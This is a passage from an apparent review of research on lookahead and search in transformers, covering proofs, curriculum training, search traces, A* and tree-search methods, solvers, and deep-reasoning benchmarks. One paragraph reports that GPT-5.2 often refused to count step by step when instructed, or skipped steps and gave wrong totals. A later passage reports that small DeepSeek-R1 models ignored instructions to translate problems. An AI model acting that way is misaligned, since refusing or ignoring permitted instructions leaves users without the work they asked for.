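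### What more layers make possible

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a theorem about layers and lookahead, with proofs checked in the programming language Lean. It concerns a transformer that writes out a depth-first search and looks ahead before each move. With n layers, where n is at least 3, such a transformer can have a horizon of

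L = 1 + 2ⁿ⁻³

Before each move, the transformer checks whether the goal is at most L − 1 steps beyond any unvisited neighbor of the current node. If so, it moves to the first such neighbor. Otherwise, it continues with an ordinary depth-first search. The horizon L is 2 with three layers, 9 with six and 257 with eleven.

The construction works much like path merging. The first layer copies the endpoints of the arrows, the second collects each node's direct neighbors, and the last chooses the move. Each of the n − 3 layers between the second and the last doubles the search distance.

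The theorem states that suitable weights exist under three conditions. First, every token must be able to draw on every other token, as in the main networks of the path-merging study. In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier ones. Second, the network's width must grow in proportion to the number of nodes, so a network of fixed width is guaranteed to work only up to some graph size. Third, the numbers inside the network need more digits as the graph grows.

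Even under these conditions, the transformer may not take the shortest path. Suppose the current node has arrows to both the goal and a node V, and V also has an arrow to the goal. With a horizon of 2, both neighbors pass the check. If V comes first in the order, the transformer goes through V and takes two moves instead of one. The theorem also does not guarantee a more efficient search in the worst case. Ma and Sojoudi prove such a guarantee only for a stronger rule that always picks the neighbor nearest the goal, and they do not show that their transformer follows it.

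The theorem also does not show that training would find these weights. Ma and Sojoudi have a separate result about learning, but it covers a two-layer transformer whose first layer is fixed in advance, trained on a specially designed set of problems. That transformer learns to write a depth-first search on graphs it has not seen, but it doesn't look beyond the current node's neighbors. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training can produce a long lookahead.

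### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to search balanced graphs of increasing size, using 14 random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task within 236 million examples fell to nearly zero.

On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks improved faster at first but then got stuck at the same level as smaller ones. Saparov and colleagues found no relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to get past that point. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but they still struggled with large graphs. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce robust search, though they said much larger models might behave differently. They suggested a curriculum, in which training moves from easy problems to hard ones.

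The study by Xu and colleagues gives a reason to expect a curriculum to work. Their path-star models had more trouble discovering a search method than carrying it out. Each model first learned to name any neighbor of the start node, which is equivalent to guessing. It then either found the complete method or memorized its training puzzles. Adding layers to the small transformer did not raise the depth at which discovery failed.

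Once a model has found the method, a deeper puzzle only requires more rounds of the same operation. When models failed on puzzles deeper than those they had trained on, they often named a node on the correct arm but at the wrong position. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. One would expect them from a search that works backward from the goal and stops too early.

Xu and colleagues also trained their small transformer to write out the steps of the backward search, then gradually removed those steps from its training. It learned to solve two-armed puzzles six steps deep without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached without this training.

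### Training in stages

In October 2026, Huang, Nickell and colleagues tested a curriculum on pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. The problems are proofs in English with invented words, such as "If Krystal is ugphi, then they are nwazao." The model sees the premises, the goal and the start of the proof, and has to write the next step without writing out any reasoning first.

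The first stage contains only problems with small lookaheads, and each later stage raises the maximum by a fixed amount. The model moves on when it gets 98% of its recent training problems right. Every stage still includes the easier problems so that the model doesn't forget them. The stock of invented words grows along with the lookahead, which also helped. When the full stock was available from the start, the same amount of computation got the model to a lookahead of only 96 instead of 128.

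The main comparison used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. One copy followed the curriculum in steps of 8, while another trained on the full range of lookaheads from the beginning. When the range ended at 128 or below, both copies reached 98% accuracy, but the copy without a curriculum needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. With a range up to 256, the copy with the curriculum still reached 98%, while the other leveled off at about 45%. The deepest problems have two branches, so 45% is close to the score from picking a branch at random.

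The 98% is an average over lookaheads from 1 to 256, so it doesn't show how the model did at 256. A model that was perfect up to 246 and guessed between two branches on the last ten values would also score 98%. Either way, the model was searching far deeper than in any earlier experiment. If it doubled its reach in every layer, nine layers would be enough for 256 steps. But Huang and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so it is unclear whether the model used path merging.

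The model got stuck at 128 when the maximum rose in steps of 64, and at 192 when it rose in steps of 32. Very small steps avoided this but made training slow. Larger steps make the training more like training with no curriculum.

### Is there a ceiling?

Progress slowed as the lookahead grew. Huang and colleagues describe the slowdown with a curve that levels off, called a saturating exponential:

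L = Lₘₐₓ · (1 − exp(−(C / C₀)ᵏ))

Here L is the lookahead the model has reached and C is the computation used in training so far. The constants C₀ and k set how quickly the curve rises. Lₘₐₓ, which the team calls the model's maximum intrinsic lookahead, is the ceiling the curve approaches but never reaches. The main alternative was a power law, L = a · Cᵖ, which also rises more slowly as C grows but has no ceiling.

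For these fits, the team ran the curriculum in steps of 1. The Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same text.

| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 | 49–57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 | 78–83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 | 175–315 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 | 304–404 |

A still smaller model, Pythia-160M, got stuck at 9.

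The estimated ceiling is reliable only if the saturating curve describes the models' progress well. To test this, Huang and colleagues fitted the saturating curve and the power law to the first 70% of each model's stages and used them to predict the rest. The saturating curve did better for all four models. For Pythia-1.4B, its typical error was 0.7 steps, against 16 for the power law. Neither formula predicted Qwen3-0.6B's progress well, with errors of 17 steps for the saturating curve and 24 for the power law.

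Successive points on one training curve are not independent, which weakens this test. The team therefore ran a stricter test, which predicted how many rounds of training each new stage would take. The saturating curve had a significant advantage for three of the models but none for Pythia-2.8B, and for Pythia-1.4B the advantage depended on where the team split the data. The evidence for a ceiling is thus weakest for the largest model. Its supposed limit of 235 is mostly extrapolation, because the model had reached only 57% of it.

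The slowdown itself is clear. Pythia-1.4B used about 42% of its total computation to get from 70 to 75. According to the fitted curve, reaching 80 would take roughly three and a half times all the computation it had used.

Scale clearly helped the Pythia models, whereas the earlier study found that more parameters made no difference. But the two studies differ in more than the curriculum. The earlier networks were tiny and started from random weights, while the Pythia models had already been trained on ordinary text. With equal computation, starting from pretrained instead of random weights raised the lookahead of Pythia-1.4B from 23 to 63 and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 35 to 244. Since the comparison of sizes included only pretrained models, it doesn't show whether scale would also help a model that follows the curriculum from scratch.

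Size is not the only factor either, because Qwen3-0.6B has a higher fitted ceiling than Pythia models more than twice its size. The ceilings therefore apply to particular models under a particular training method, not to transformers in general.

### Does it carry over to other problems?

Huang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48 and tested it on 14 reasoning benchmarks. One was an extended version of PrOntoQA with proofs of up to 64 hops, in which the model had to answer "true" or "false" without writing any reasoning. It got 57.1% right, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without a curriculum, 53.1% for the original model, and 50% expected from guessing. The gain is statistically significant but modest.

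Results on the other benchmarks varied. Training with the curriculum led to higher scores than training without it on 11 of the 14 benchmarks, and 8 of these gains were significant. The largest gain was on one version of ProofWriter, from 40.6% to 54.9%. But the original model scored higher than the curriculum-trained one on four benchmarks, and a model given the same amount of training on ordinary instructions did so on six. All of these scores come from a single training run per model.

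The PrOntoQA result is also weak evidence about greedy reasoning. The extended questions arrange their concepts in a single long chain, so they mainly test whether a model can follow many hops without writing them down, not whether it picks the right branch at a deep fork. The model also never writes a proof in which it could take a wrong turn. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether a longer internal lookahead leads to shorter written reasoning and less backtracking.

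Few language models have had such training. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached its limit at seven steps on the path-star puzzle, far fewer than a model with 600 million parameters managed on the task it was trained for, after a suitable curriculum. At deeper forks without surface clues, a model like GPT-5.4 has to explore the branches in writing to do better than guessing.

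## What makes a model explore alternatives?

A model that writes before it answers can use its text to record which branches it has tried, what they led to and which remain, so none of this has to fit into a single forward pass. But a model might not use its text this way, and putting examples of depth-first search in the prompt made little difference in 2022. Since then, researchers have either trained models to search in their text or used a separate program to control the search.

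### What written steps can compute

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much a transformer can compute in principle, given the number of tokens it writes before answering. One of their examples is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one node to another. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from the premises in PrOntoQA is the same problem, because every rule there has a single condition.

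| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what very shallow circuits can compute, which excludes graph connectivity |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not graph connectivity |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can compute |
| About n² | Graph connectivity |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

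The negative results depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. They also concern graphs of unlimited size, so they don't contradict the long lookaheads that Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained into models with a fixed number of layers.

To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's position, then finds the last symbol written there. The machine can run a depth-first search by storing the list of unexplored forks on the tape. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can also handle rules with several conditions, like those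 in ProofWriter. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes such results and notes that a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer, but training may not find them. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small networks to write out a depth-first search, and the networks still struggled with large graphs, although the search was well within what such networks can express.

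### How many tokens a search needs

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies how short a chain of thought can be and still determine whether a path exists. It uses a simplified model of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the text is split in two, a BAPO producing the next token can carry across the split only a short summary of the first part and a few individual tokens from it. These limits stay the same however long the text becomes.

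Tomlinson and colleagues proved that on a graph with m arrows, such a model needs a number of tokens at least proportional to m in the worst case. For any chain much shorter than that, they can construct two graphs with different answers that the model cannot distinguish at any step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. They also describe a written graph search that needs at most on the order of n² tokens for n nodes. The two bounds match on dense graphs, where m is also about n², but leave a gap on sparse graphs.

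When every node has exactly one outgoing arrow, a model needs only k tokens to follow k arrows, however many other arrows the graph contains. It could follow ten rules out of a thousand in ten tokens, because it would never have to choose between arrows. When nodes can have several outgoing arrows, the number of tokens needed can depend on the size of the whole graph.

The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so it does not give an exact number of tokens for a particular graph. The team tested GPT-5.2 on graphs with up to 101 nodes and at most three times as many arrows. Accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew when reasoning was turned off, but was nearly perfect at every effort setting when it was on. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to graph size.

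The team also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and let it reason in its visible answer. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote out a graph search. Limiting it to 50 or 100 words lowered its accuracy on the larger graphs, but with 200 words it was nearly perfect even on graphs with 101 nodes. This suggests that the model's usual reasoning is longer than necessary.

On another task, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a string contained more ones than zeros. Counting the ones step by step would have solved it, but in its visible answer the model often refused to do this, even when instructed to, or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total. With its internal reasoning on, it solved the same task almost perfectly. So a model can take a shortcut even when it is capable of a reliable procedure.

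### Training on searches instead of solutions

Most text shows finished solutions without the failed attempts that came before them. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the number game Countdown to test what happens when a model learns from those attempts too. One problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A finished solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A search trace for the same problem starts with 74 − 44 = 30, lists four other first moves and explores what could follow each of the five. It then returns to the first move and reaches 18 through 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

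The team wrote 12 search strategies, all versions of breadth-first or depth-first search with simple rules of thumb, and ran them on 500,000 problems. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. The team trained one small model on records of all these searches, including the failures, and an identical model on a correct solution to every problem. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of the problems and the other solved 25.73%.

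The search model writes much more text per problem, and a problem counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in that text, so it effectively gets several attempts where the other model gets one. The result shows that the model learned to recover from bad choices, but not that it made better choices at each fork.

The model did not simply copy one of the 12 strategies. Further training, either on its own successes or with a reward for correct and short searches, raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

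The main drawback is the length of the traces. With five numbers instead of four, a trace can run to 60,000 tokens, but the model could process only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that Stream of Search keeps its traces short by using rules of thumb to narrow the search, which somewhat reduces performance. The method also needs a program that can already search the problem to produce the traces. Such a program is easy to write for Countdown, the only task the team tested, but not for most problems people give language models.

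### Backtracking without examples

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that learned to turn back without any search traces, mainly from rewards for correct answers. Training compares the 16 attempts at each question with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose 4 attempts are right and receive 1, while the other 12 receive 0. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that turn back from dead ends succeed more often, turning back becomes more common.

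This signal is crude, because the useful "wait" gets the same credit as a pointless calculation in the same attempt. When all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so training can't favor the one that came closest.

According to DeepSeek, its model explored more alternative solutions as training went on. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the company raised the limit on responses from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This fits the idea that a model needs enough tokens to explore alternatives, though a longer response does not necessarily contain more exploration.

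Much of the text that looks like reconsideration does not change the model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. After a model reached its first answer, the rest of its reasoning mostly repeated or justified that answer and rarely overturned it. *AhaPro* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers, GPT-5.5 corrected 5.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 4.0%. In some cases a model found a better idea but dropped it later in its reasoning.

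These rates count only corrections made after a first answer, so a model could have a low correction rate and still backtrack often within a proof. In Fae's problem, for example, a model that reaches "meat-eater" and then goes back to try "mammal" has not yet given an answer, so its backtracking would not appear in the figures.

### Learning which branch to try first

A model that picks better branches needs to backtrack less. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, tried to teach this with A\* (pronounced "A star"), a classic search algorithm from 1968. A\* keeps a queue of facts that it could use next and gives each one a priority:

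f(c) = w(c) + h(c)

The cost so far, w(c), is the number of levels of deduction needed to reach the fact c. The cost to go, h(c), is an estimate of how many more levels separate c from the goal. A\* repeatedly takes the fact with the lowest w(c) + h(c) from the queue, adds whatever follows from it, and stops when it reaches the goal.

In Fae's problem, "Fae is a mammal" is one hop from the start and one from the goal, so f = 1 + 1 = 2. "Fae is a carnivore" is also one hop from the start, but it never leads to the goal, so its true distance to the goal is infinite. With perfect estimates, A\* explores "Fae is a mammal" first. If h is 0 for every fact, the two tie, and A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores the facts nearest the start first. Unlike the greedy search in the first section, A\* keeps the rejected fact in the queue and can return to it if the preferred branch turns out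 worse than estimated. As long as h never overestimates the true distance to the goal, A\* finds the shortest proof.

Perfect estimates require knowing the solution, so the team also tried one that is easier to compute. It treats any single condition of a rule as sufficient, so "if X is blue and big, then X is nice" applies to anything blue or big. This estimate can make a goal look closer than it is, but never further away.

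Opedal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to reproduce searches by A\* or Dijkstra's algorithm. Each step of a search gave the premises, the rule and the conclusion. In one example, the goal is to prove that Gary is quiet, and the search derives in turn that Gary is furry, smart, cold and quiet. The step deriving "smart" is valid but unnecessary, so the proof takes four steps instead of three.

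The second stage was reinforcement learning. A wrong proof earned nothing. In the versions based on A\*, a correct proof earned a reward that amounts to

r = 2^(1 − x/x\*)

where x is the sum of the priorities of the facts that the model used and x\* is the same sum for A\* itself. A proof that matched A\* earned 1, and one with twice the total earned ½. For comparison, the team also tried a reward for correctness alone and one that counted steps.

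On ProofWriter problems with proofs at least three levels deep, training on 9,207 problems of the same kind raised Llama-3.2-3B from about 0% correct proofs to 93.5% at best. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, scored 79.6% with only ten worked examples in its prompt. The result shows that a small model can learn this sort of search, but not that it reasons better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in general.

Rewarding only correctness gave the most accurate models on ProofWriter, but the other rewards gave shorter searches. This trade-off between accuracy and efficiency was sharper on the larger graphs from Rameshkumar and colleagues' generator, with lookaheads of 5 to 10 and four to eight branches from the start. After the first stage, models that had learned from A\* with perfect estimates wrote efficient proofs but solved few problems. Those that had learned from Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores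 widely, solved the most problems but wrote many unnecessary steps.

This agrees with the Countdown result. A search with perfect estimates almost never enters a wrong branch, so its traces are close to finished solutions and contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. A model trained on these traces must also estimate distances to the goal that it cannot easily calculate. Reinforcement learning was ineffective for the 1-billion-parameter model that had first learned from perfect estimates on the larger graphs.

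### Searching without words

Writing out a search takes many tokens, and each token commits the text to one branch. Continuous thought, a method from Hao and colleagues, avoids both problems by letting the model reason for several steps without choosing words. At each of these steps, the model receives its previous internal state as input instead of a written token. This state is a long list of numbers, so it could in principle represent "carnivore" and "mammal" together, and later steps could drop the one that leads nowhere. This would resemble breadth-first search.

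Models of this kind can also switch answers as they compute. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favored at each internal step on multiple-choice questions. On 32% of the questions, the model favored one answer for at least three steps in a row and later settled on another. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, and 52% of the reversals ended at the right answer. The first choice thus often followed surface similarity, as a greedy choice would, and further computation corrected some of these errors.

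Accuracy was 34% higher on questions where the model reversed itself. The reversals may not have caused the difference, because the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. With continuous thought, unlike the written methods, nobody can read the intermediate steps, so a program cannot check whether they are valid.

### Putting a program in charge of the search

Another approach leaves the model as it is and has an outside program manage the branches. In a method called tree of thoughts, the program gets several possible next steps from the model, has the model rate them, and decides which to continue. Because the program records every branch, it can return to any of them.

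The program still needs a good rule for when to switch. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, compared a guided depth-first search with Levin tree search, which always continues from the state with the lowest value of

cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

Here g(s) is the number of steps taken to reach the state s, and π(s) is the probability the model assigns to those steps. Suppose a model gives "carnivore" a probability of 0.51 and "mammal" 0.49. Depth-first search enters the carnivore branch and stays there until the branch ends. Levin tree search also tries "carnivore" first, because its g(s)/π(s) is 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96, compared with 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04 for "mammal". But if the next step in the carnivore branch is "meat-eater", its ratio is at least 2/0.51 ≈ 3.92, even if the model gives that step a probability of 1, so the search switches to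 "mammal".

Pendurkar and Sharon tested both methods on 500 PrOntoQA questions with true facts and three to five hops, and compared each whole proof with the reference:

| Model | Levin tree search | Guided depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 21.6% | 12.8% |

Depth-first search had enough budget to finish on every question, so lack of time does not explain its failure. Both methods stop at the first branch in which the model states an answer, and a wrong branch can end in a confident wrong answer as easily as in a visible dead end. Depth-first search commits to one branch early and is more likely to stop there, since backtracking helps only if something signals that the branch has failed.

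Guided depth-first search also takes a lot of computation, because rating a step requires another call to the model. Levin tree search avoids these extra calls, but it relies on the model's own probabilities. With the smaller models, both searches failed on most questions. If a model assigns a higher probability to a wrong proof than to the right one, as text-davinci-002 did in Polly's case, Levin tree search would go wrong too.

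A simpler way to explore is to sample many separate chains and take a vote, as in self-consistency. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy and token use of this method with those of a single chain. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a single chain from Qwen3-8B got 68.7% right and used 0.6 million tokens in total. A vote among 32 chains got 80.1% right but used 20.2 million tokens, about 34 times as many.

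The paper's own method writes the beginning of one chain, finds the point where the model was least confident, and samples 32 continuations from there. It reached 81.8% with 14.2 million tokens. The token savings varied, and on graduate-level science questions the method used 25% fewer tokens with a version of DeepSeek-R1 but lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 62.1%. The least confident point is not always where the choice of continuation most affects the answer, and any mistake before that point carries over into all 32 continuations.

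### Handing over the logic

Outside programs can also take over parts of the reasoning. In selection-inference, the model first selects a few premises and then, in a separate call, draws a conclusion from those premises alone. This addresses a weakness that Creswell and colleagues observed in 2022. Models handled single inferences reasonably well but broke down when they had to combine several, as Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) recount in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. However, the method is still greedy if the model never reconsiders which premises it selected.

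LogicGuide, another such system, uses a logic engine to work out which conclusions follow and restricts the model to choosing among them. In the 2022 proof about Alex, this would have blocked the invented rule that numpuses are jompuses. It would still have allowed the misleading step to "Alex is a vumpus", because that step is valid and the engine doesn't plan which valid steps to take.

Backward chaining starts from the conclusion and works back to the premises. To prove that Fae is warm-blooded, it looks for a rule that ends in "warm-blooded", finds that mammals are warm-blooded, and makes "Fae is a mammal" the new goal. Cats are mammals and Fae is a cat, so the proof is complete without considering carnivores. LAMBADA uses a language model for the steps of this procedure, such as finding matching rules and breaking a goal into smaller ones. In SymBa, a later system that Wang and colleagues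 describe, a symbolic solver controls the backward search and calls the language model only when it needs a new premise. Working backward helps less when many rules lead to the same conclusion. If the premises also stated that birds and bats are warm-blooded, for example, the backward search would have several rules to choose from.

A model can also translate the problem into formal logic and leave all the deduction to a solver. The solver searches systematically, so greedy reasoning is no longer a concern. Earlier systems of this kind were much more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting. Logic-LM, for example, raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by about 12 percentage points.

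Wang and colleagues found that this advantage had almost disappeared on the standard benchmarks. They tested four models from 2025, allowing one attempt per question and no repair of faulty translations. On PrOntoQA questions with five hops and invented names, where text-davinci-002 had proved about half of its conclusions, all four models got 100% of the labels right with either method. The ProofWriter results were nearly as high:

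| Model | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% | 98.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% | 98.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87% | 98.61% |
| GPT-5 | 98.60% | 98.66% |

These scores count final answers only, so they do not show how many of the written proofs were correct.

Solvers still helped with longer deductions. On new problems the team generated, the two methods did about equally well up to five steps, but the solver led by 5 percentage points at 6 to 9 steps and by 14 points at 14 to 17 steps. The team discarded every problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some problems that are hard for language models, so the real gap may be larger.

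Accuracy also fell more with chain of thought than with the solver as the number of rules grew. With chain of thought, it fell from 89.0% on the fifth of problems with the fewest rules to 65.1% on the fifth with the most, compared with a fall from 90.9% to 75.7% with the solver. Problems with more rules may be harder in other ways, so the extra rules may not account for the whole drop.

The solver's results declined because the translations got worse. In longer problems, the models defined the same property twice or applied a rule to the wrong thing, so the solver applied valid logic to a faulty description. Small models often failed even earlier. The 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the problems in ordinary language instead of translating them as instructed, so the solver had nothing to run.

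## Do the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 still fail?

The reasoning models of 2025 got every label right on the five-hop questions that text-davinci-002 did poorly on, so researchers now need much larger problems to make such models fail. Even models released in the summer of 2026 fail on some of these. A model may fail on a large problem because it makes a bad choice at a fork, but it may also overlook a premise, lose track of what it has proved, or stop before it has searched every branch.

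### Graphs that need real lookahead

A graph can be large and still require very little search. In the hard category of NLGraph, a benchmark from 2023, a model must decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph of at least 26. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 got 77% right. Rameshkumar and colleagues later gave the same graphs to newer models and asked for the path as well as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, while two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, scored 79% and 75%.

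These graphs are so dense that most nodes are only a step or two apart. In a random graph with N nodes, where each pair is connected with probability p, the average distance is about

d = (ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + ½

where γ ≈ 0.577 is a mathematical constant. With N = 26 and p = 0.3, the lowest values in the hard category, d is about 1.8. Lookahead can't exceed the distance to the goal, so on average it is at most 1.8 too.

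Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), in which they set the lookahead directly. Its 2,220 problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and start with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, except for some chains that never branch. Each graph comes in two forms. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of arrows, written as pairs of numbers, and must write the whole path. In the other, it reads English rules with invented words, such as "If someone is zdedoa, they are vupon", and must name only the next step of the proof.

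On the number graphs, the reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the other two, but their accuracy fell steeply at lookaheads of around 100 to 200 and then reached zero. It fell at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The team could afford to test the larger o3 at only a few lookaheads. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

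The English proofs were harder, and the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of around 16 to 32. It then settled at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the same as guessing, so a score well above zero is weak evidence of reasoning here. GPT-4o scored highest on the hardest proofs, apparently because it wrote fewer than ten tokens on average and guessed.

Token limits explain little of this, though critics blamed them for similar collapses reported in a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits. As the lookahead grew, all the models wrote more up to a point, then wrote less on the hardest problems.

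### Failing where there is nothing to choose

The chains in DeepRD have up to 1,536 arrows and no forks. The models did much better on them than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly at large depths, which choosing the wrong branch cannot explain.

When the team listed a chain's arrows in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. The path and the answer were as long as before, so Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models lack reasoning ability rather than tokens. The result also suggests that the models have trouble finding the next arrow, which is always on the next line in a sorted list but is somewhere among hundreds of others in a shuffled one.

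R1's written reasoning supports this. The researchers read 20 attempts in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path and 20 in which it gave a wrong path, all on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. They sorted the mistakes by hand, and one attempt could contain several:

| Mistake in R1's reasoning | "No path" (20 attempts) | Wrong path (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a listed arrow partway along | 15 | 13 |
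| Missed an arrow at the start, and with it a whole branch | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an arrow | 2 | 16 |

In one attempt, R1 needed the arrow from 860 to 227 but wrongly wrote that the list did not contain it. In another, it found one arrow leaving the start and wrongly wrote that there were no others. After such a mistake, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. R1 had overlooked the right branch rather than chosen the wrong one over it, so the cause differs from that of the greedy reasoning of 2022, although the result looks similar. Most of the wrong paths also contained an invented arrow, much as text-davinci-002 had invented a rule at the end of its branch.

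These failures come from one model on very hard graphs. They don't show how often misreading causes failures at a lookahead of 30, where performance on the English proofs had already collapsed.

Reasoning models rarely fail on shorter chains. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models random lists of equalities among up to 144 variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. R1's error rate was 0.04% when three equalities separated the two variables and 0.78% when seven did. Its error rate peaked at about 3.4%, among the lists with the longest chains. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning had peak error rates near 1%.

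With its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 85% of the time at a distance of three, much worse than guessing. Two variables joined by a chain are always equal, so the model must have answered "no" in most of these cases. Newer models have the same tendency on larger problems.

### Checking proofs, and graphs from the real world

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested whether the models could check a finished proof, which requires no search for a path. They took proofs from NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, and changed one line in each, for example by replacing "closed interval" with "open interval". The models had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if not, find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer.

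It also dropped on long, unaltered proofs, in which the models reported errors. Some of those errors may be real, because the collection is noisy and a longer proof has more room for them. The test therefore can't cleanly separate the models' mistakes from flaws in the proofs.

To find out how often people would meet such hard problems, the team measured lookahead in large real-world graphs, including one built from Wikidata. In the Wikidata graph, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so the models of 2025 should manage most pairs of nodes. But the rare cases can be extreme. Counting the asteroids found between one of Jupiter's large Trojan asteroids and 4239 Goodman would take a model 177 hops through Wikidata. Branching also has a long tail. A node with seven outgoing arrows is at about the 75th percentile, but some datasets contain nodes with thousands.

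The comparison looks worse for mathematics. Half of the proofs in NaturalProofs have more than about 16 lines and a quarter have more than about 32, which is where the models collapsed on DeepRD's English proofs. The researchers treat the number of lines in a mathematical proof as its lookahead because, in a rich enough logic, the valid next steps never run out. For example, from x = y, one can conclude xz = yz for any z. But anyone who knows some mathematics can dismiss most of those steps at a glance. DeepRD's invented words remove this kind of knowledge, so the same lookahead may not be equally difficult in the two datasets.

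### Proofs with thousands of parts

The newest version of a model in the DeepRD tests dates from May 2025. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. Their benchmark, ProLong, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. One of their examples contains this rule:

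```
may_access(Employee, System) :-
    approved(System, Employee), trained(Employee).
```

Under this rule, an employee may access a system if the employee is approved for it and has completed training. To prove that Alice may access a payroll system, the model has to prove both conditions. Her training is a listed fact, but approval has its own conditions, so the proof continues backward until every condition ends in a fact. The model must also track the order of the names, which changes between "may_access" and "approved".

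ProLong has 2,400 questions, with depths from 0 to 22. Half of the conclusions are provable. In the other half, the generator has altered one fact that the proof needs. Each relation has only one rule, so there is no need to backtrack.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains, but a rule can have several conditions, and all of them must hold. The proofs are therefore trees, and "depth 22" means far more than 22 steps. Each relation needs proving once, so the number of relations gives the size of a complete proof (all figures are medians):

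| Depth | Rules | Facts | Statements to prove | Length of the program in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 |
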